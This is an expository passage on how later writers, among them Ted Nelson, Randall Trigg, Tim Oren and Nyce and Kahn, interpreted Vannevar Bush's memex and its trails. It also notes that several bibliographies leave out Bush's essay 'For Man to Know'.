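Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", cited "Memex Revisited" in 1972. He read Bush as rejecting indexing and proposing new kinds of document, so he thought the field of information retrieval had been wrong to adopt Bush as its founder. Nelson also thought trails were too limited, because they run in sequence and give the reader a choice only where two of them cross. A computer could store text that branches in any direction, and trails would be one simple case.

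According to Landow, the computer scientist Randall Trigg objects that this generalization lost Bush's idea of a link as mainly a step in a meaningful sequence, because later hypertext treated it as a relation between two points. Bush's example of the man with the Turkish bow gives the objection some support, since the man hands his friend an ordered argument, which an unordered set of links would not provide. Tim Oren, another contributor to the 1991 collection, considers the adaptive memex the important one and likens it to a software agent that acts while its user is away.

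Each of them found something close to his own work in Bush, which Landow says is common. Linda Smith classified citations of the memex for the same book and found that few of those who cited it showed much understanding of Bush's proposal.

According to Nyce and Kahn, Bush first presented the memex as a "memory extender" and later as an intellectual partner, then retreated from fully equating people with machines. Barnet focuses more on the hardware and begins with the Differential Analyzer, whereas Nyce and Kahn think Bush took his design method from the Selector.

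Neither sequence includes "For Man to Know". The seven texts by Bush that Nyce and Kahn reprint date from 1933, 1941, 1945, the late 1950s, the 1960s and 1970. Barnet's list of works has nothing by Bush between 1945 and "Memex II", and Monoskop's bibliography of the memex omits the 1955 essay. These lists cover writings about the memex, so their compilers could have known the essay and left it out because it was about something else.
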